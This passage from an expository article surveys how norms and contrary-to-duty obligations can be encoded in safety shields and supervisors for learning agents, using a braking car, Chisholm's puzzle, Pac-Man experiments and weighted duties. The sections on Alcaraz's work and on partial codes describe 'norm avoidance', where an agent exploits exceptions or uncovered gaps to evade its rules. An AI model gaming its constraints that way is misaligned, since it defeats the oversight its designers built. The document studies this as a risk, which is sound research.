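$$\neg C\wedge\neg(C\wedge\neg B)\;=\;\neg C\wedge(\neg C\vee B)\;=\;\neg C$$

The last step holds because ¬C already makes ¬C ∨ B true, whatever B stands for. A duty to accelerate during a collision would drop out in the same way.

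Suppose the car is sliding on ice, and each of its five actions ends in a collision with probability 0.9. Every action then has a safety of 0.1, so shielding leaves the policy unchanged. A car whose base policy accelerates half the time and brakes one time in ten will keep doing so. The safety loss doesn't help either, because no action is safer than the others. If every action is certain to end in a collision, the shielding formula is undefined.

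Braking usually makes a collision less likely, so the shield favours it. The duty to brake disappears when braking can no longer prevent the collision but could still make it less severe.

Deleting the line `unsafe :- crash` would bring back the duty to brake, but it would also make braking an exception to the ban on collisions, so a car that brakes as it hits something would count as perfectly safe. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss the difference between an exception and a duty that applies once another is broken, using rules for a cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. The seaside location is an exception, so a fence there breaks no rule, whatever its colour. Elsewhere, a white fence is better than one of another colour, but it still breaks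 the rule against fences.

### Chisholm's puzzle and the gentle murderer

Philosophers met this problem long before programmers did. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard version adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(p) means that p is obligatory. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that it can't handle four ordinary sentences, which Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give in roughly this form:

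1. Jones ought to go and help the neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, Jones tells them in advance.
3. If Jones doesn't go, Jones ought not to tell them.
4. Jones doesn't go.

In standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the neighbours, while 3 and 4 imply that Jones ought not to. An axiom of the logic rules out contradictory duties, so the four sentences can't all be true, although they seem consistent.

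The gentle murderer paradox, also called Forrester's paradox, is closer to the car example. Murder is forbidden, but anyone who commits one ought to do it gently. Suppose Smith commits a murder, and so ought to do it gently. In standard deontic logic, a duty extends to everything it implies. Murdering gently implies murdering, so Smith ought to murder. In the same way, a duty to collide while braking would imply a duty to collide.

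The safety program fails by losing a duty, whereas standard deontic logic fails by deriving a contradictory one. Standard deontic logic defines duties by what is true in ideal worlds, and a safety program sorts worlds into safe and unsafe ones. Neither system ranks the worlds that fall short of ideal or safe, so neither can express that a collision with braking is better than one without.

### Ranking the duties

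A repair should work in two situations. On the ice, where every action is equally likely to end in a collision, the car should brake. When the car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time but can avoid it by steering left, it should steer left, even though that means not braking.

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program can have several solutions, called answer sets. Each can represent one course of action. A weak constraint gives a penalty to answer sets in which some condition holds. For the car, a simplified version of their method would be:

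```
:~ crash. [1:3]
:~ crash, not act(brake). [1:2]
```

In each pair of brackets, the number before the colon is the penalty and the number after it is the level. The solver minimises penalties at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. If all actions lead to a collision, they have the same penalty at level 3, so the solver chooses braking, which has the lowest penalty at level 2. If steering left avoids the collision, it has the lowest penalty at level 3, so the solver chooses it. The car therefore passes both tests.

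The method does not use probabilities, however, and adding them would make the strict ranking a problem. If the solver minimised expected penalties level by level, the car would choose a 0.899 chance of colliding at full speed over a 0.900 chance of colliding while braking, so slight sensor noise could determine whether it brakes.

Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on a version of Pac-Man in which "ethical" rules forbid eating some of the ghosts. A trained agent played 1,000 games while the program filtered out moves that broke the rules. They compared their method with an earlier supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues, which uses defeasible logic, where rules normally hold but can have exceptions.

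| Rule | Supervisor | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | Defeasible logic | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Eat no ghosts | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | Defeasible logic | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |
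| Three ranked duties | Weak constraints | 89.9% | 0.002 | 0.043 | 6.7 s |

Both supervisors prevented nearly all violations. The difference in the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. When only the blue ghost was off limits, Pac-Man ate it less often under weak constraints but also won fewer games, probably because he would lose a game rather than eat the ghost.

The last row is the most similar to the car's problem. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. A violation can therefore trigger the duty to stop, as it does the car's duty to brake. The published results don't include how often Pac-Man stopped, so they don't show whether it fulfilled this duty.

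The experiment also shows that even a simple norm can take a lot of work to encode. Pac-Man can't directly choose not to eat a ghost, only where to move, so Hatschka and colleagues had to write constraints for each relative position from which a move could end in eating one.

### Dropping a duty once it is broken

Gupta and colleagues also use answer set programming, but they write obligations as strict constraints that stop applying after a violation. For the car, their method gives:

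```
crash :- not -crash, not crash.
:- crash, not act(brake).
```

Here `-crash` means the program has positively established that there is no crash. The first line rules out every answer set without `-crash`, unless other rules or facts establish a crash. If they do, the second line requires braking, so the car passes the test on the ice.

It fails the other test. If braking leads to a collision and steering left avoids it, the program accepts both actions. Once the car has chosen to brake, the collision follows from another rule, and this switches off the duty not to collide. Gupta and colleagues' version of Chisholm's puzzle behaves the same way. Without the fact that Jones stays at home, the program accepts two worlds, one in which Jones goes and tells the neighbours and one in which he does neither, and it does not rank the first above the second.

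Some logicians have tried to solve Chisholm's puzzle by separating the times at which the duties apply. For the car, one duty could apply until a collision becomes unavoidable and the other afterwards. Gupta and colleagues discuss a case where this is impossible because all the duties apply at the same time. There should be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there should be no warning signs, but if there are dogs, there should be warning signs. Gupta and colleagues' program correctly requires a sign if there is a dog, but it can't express that having no dog would have been better.

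### Supervisors for learning agents

From 2021 onwards, Neufeld and colleagues developed a supervisor that limits the agent at each step to actions that comply with the norms. If no action complies, the supervisor picks the least bad one. If "least bad" means breaking the fewest duties, the car brakes on the ice and steers left when that avoids the obstacle.

A supervisor of this kind corrects a trained agent without changing what it has learned. In later work by Neufeld, the agent learns from the violations themselves and gives compliance priority over its task. The feedback must then distinguish one broken duty from two. If the agent learns only whether a violation occurred, it gets the same feedback for a collision on the ice whether or not it brakes, and the duty to brake again has no effect.

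*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this work with a system called π-NoCCHIO. Advisors representing different stakeholders, such as the user or the manufacturer, give arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A judging component uses these arguments to decide whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent learns from the result. A separate algorithm extracts arguments from data, so people don't have to write them all by hand.

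Alcaraz also examines norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms, for example by creating circumstances in which one no longer applies. Suppose collisions are allowed on a crash-test track. A car that gains time by colliding could learn to detour through the track without breaking a rule. An agent can find more such opportunities in a program with more exceptions.

### Probability thresholds

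*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever results from the actions with the highest expected value. This can produce a duty to brake without a special rule. If colliding while braking has a higher value than colliding without braking, braking is obligatory from the moment the car starts to slide.

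Their learning algorithm has no such values. Instead, a designer supplies a requirement, such as reaching the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.95, and the algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward while meeting it. The algorithm has to start from a policy that meets the requirement, but on the ice no policy does, so it can't begin.

A designer could avoid the equivalence with thresholds, for example by limiting the probability of a collision to 5 per cent and that of a collision without braking to 1 per cent. The stricter limit adds a requirement, but the car must still satisfy both limits, so thresholds don't help on the ice either.

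Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two problems, one with four states and one with six. It met the requirements but sometimes settled on a policy that no single change could improve, although a better one existed. In the larger problem, the agent needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard. Even with the best amount of random exploration, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The experiments didn't include conflicting duties or duties that follow a violation.

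### A weight for each duty

The simplest repair that works with probabilities is to treat the duties as separate and give each a weight. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) add up the weights of the norms an action violates. They observe that, for any positive weights, breaking both duties gives a higher total than breaking only the original one.

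For the car, the weights could be 0.8 for any collision and a further 0.2 for a collision without braking. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the corresponding violation gives an expected penalty.

| | Ice: brake | Ice: accelerate | Obstacle: brake | Obstacle: steer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of a collision without braking | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
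| Expected cost | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 − expected cost | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

A planner that picks the lowest cost passes both tests. A probabilistic logic shield can use the last row in place of action safety, and two lines of ProbLog are enough to compute it:

```
acceptable :- not(crash).
0.2::acceptable :- crash, act(brake).
```

This raises the probability of braking on the ice from 0.10 to 0.24. If a collision is certain whatever the car does, the car always brakes. The original formula was undefined in that case.

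But the repair weakens the protection against avoidable collisions. With the original shield, the car never brakes in front of the obstacle, because braking there has a safety of zero. With the new rules and a base policy that is equally likely to brake or steer left, the car brakes and hits the obstacle one time in six. Lowering the 0.2 to 0.01 reduces this to about one time in a hundred, but then the car on the ice brakes with a probability of only 0.11. The proof that shielding never lowers policy safety now applies to `acceptable` rather than to the absence of collisions. The 0.2 is also a judgement about how much braking matters, so it can't be checked against accident records.

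An engineer could avoid this trade-off by leaving the shield unchanged and adding an emergency routine that brakes whenever no available action is safe enough. This requires a cut-off, but only for emergencies.

### Permissions and conflicts

A safety program permits whatever its rules don't make unsafe. It therefore can't distinguish an action the law expressly allows from one that nobody considered. The difference matters when the rules change. If drivers have an express right to stop on the hard shoulder after a breakdown, a new general ban on stopping there may leave that right intact. But the program has no record of the right unless somebody writes it as an exception to the new ban.

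Some permissions give a person discretion. Under the Nationality Act, the Secretary of State may extend a certain period from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal period and another for cases in which the Secretary has decided to extend it. These rules are enough to work out who is a citizen, but they don't help the Secretary decide whether to extend the period. Similar rules would not help an autonomous agent decide when to use such a permission either.

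Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a car must move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, but must not move right if a cyclist is there. With a single safety predicate, every action is unsafe when both are present. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the duty to make way a weight of 1 and the duty to the cyclist a weight of 2. If the car can't rule out a cyclist, they compare the worst cases. Moving right could violate the duty with weight 2, while staying put violates the duty with weight 1, so the car stays put.

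They reject averages because the possible situations may not be equally likely. But a car with good sensors can estimate the probability p that a cyclist is there. The average penalty for moving right is then 2p, which is less than 1 if p is below 0.5. A car that uses averages would move right despite a 0.4 chance of hitting a cyclist, while one that uses worst cases would block an ambulance because of a 0.001 chance. Averages give a more sensible answer if the weights reflect the harm. With a weight of 100 for the cyclist, the car moves right only if p is below 0.01.

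### What is a reasonable speed?

Many laws contain terms that they don't define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" in the Nationality Act. Sergot and colleagues' program assumes that such conditions hold and attaches them to its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An official can then decide about Peter's character, but a car that must drive at a reasonable speed can't wait for someone else to decide what speed is reasonable.

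Sergot and colleagues mention another approach, rules of thumb from past cases, though these may not cover every case. For the car, one such rule might be that up to 30 kilometres an hour is reasonable near a school. Or a neural network could learn from people's judgements and output a probability of 0.7 that a speed is reasonable. This number has a clear meaning if it predicts that 70 per cent of people would accept the speed. But it then measures disagreement among people, and the shield would treat that disagreement like a 0.3 probability of hitting someone.

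*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) objects that rule-based supervisors need a complete and correct set of rules in advance, which is rarely possible for general-purpose systems. In the paper's design, a human or committee acts as an advisor who reviews individual cases. When an action was wrong, the advisor gives the reason and says what the agent should have done instead. For the car, the advisor might reject 45 kilometres an hour because children were playing beside the road. The system adds each reason to a set and applies it to later cases. This approach suits vague terms, whose meaning courts also develop case by case. But the advisor can correct the agent only after it has met a case and possibly handled it badly.

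### Probable violations and slight ones

Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour. One action is certain to take the car to 51. Another has a 10 per cent chance of taking it to 100 and otherwise keeps it within the limit. A program with the rule `unsafe :- speed > 50` gives the first action a safety of 0 and the second a safety of 0.9, so the shield blocks the trivial violation and favours the action that risks a serious one. The program measures how likely a violation is, but not how serious it would be. The drone's planner, which assigns a penalty to breaking each rule, has the same problem.

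Ranking the actions by the size of the violation reverses their order. The expected excess over the speed limit is 1 kilometre an hour for the first action and 5 for the second. Hybrid programs can represent speeds, so they can compute this excess directly. In ordinary ProbLog, a programmer could add a predicate for serious speeding with its own weight.

Accounting for severity can also replace some contrary-to-duty obligations. Braking before an unavoidable collision reduces the impact. Slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour removes 64 per cent of the car's kinetic energy, so a program that minimised expected impact energy would brake without a special rule. It would still need a separate rule for duties that don't make the collision less severe, such as a driver's duty to stop and help someone they have hit.

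### When a partial code helps

A safety program arguably doesn't need to contain the whole law. A shield that prevents most collisions seems worth having even if it includes no duty to stop and help, and the supervisors used with Pac-Man prevented nearly all violations with a few norms.

A hard shield shifts probability from the actions it blocks to the remaining ones, so it reduces harm only if the blocked actions are more harmful on average than the remaining ones. This average must include harms that the program leaves out.

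Suppose there is certainly an obstacle in front of the car, whose base policy accelerates with probability 0.5 and turns left with probability 0.1. There are pedestrians on the left, but the program has no rule about them. The shield blocks acceleration, which raises the probability of turning left to 0.2. If hitting the obstacle does 1 unit of harm, hitting the pedestrians does k units, and the other actions are harmless, the expected harm changes from 0.5 + 0.1k to 0.2k. The shield therefore reduces expected harm if k is less than 5 and increases it if k is more than 5.

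The condition is easiest to meet when the missing rules concern rare or minor harms, or when the agent has an action, such as stopping, that is harmless under nearly any rule. It is harder to meet after long training, because an agent trained under an incomplete set of rules can find high-reward actions that the rules don't cover, as in norm avoidance. The actions that the shield lets through may then be more harmful than they were when the designer tested it.
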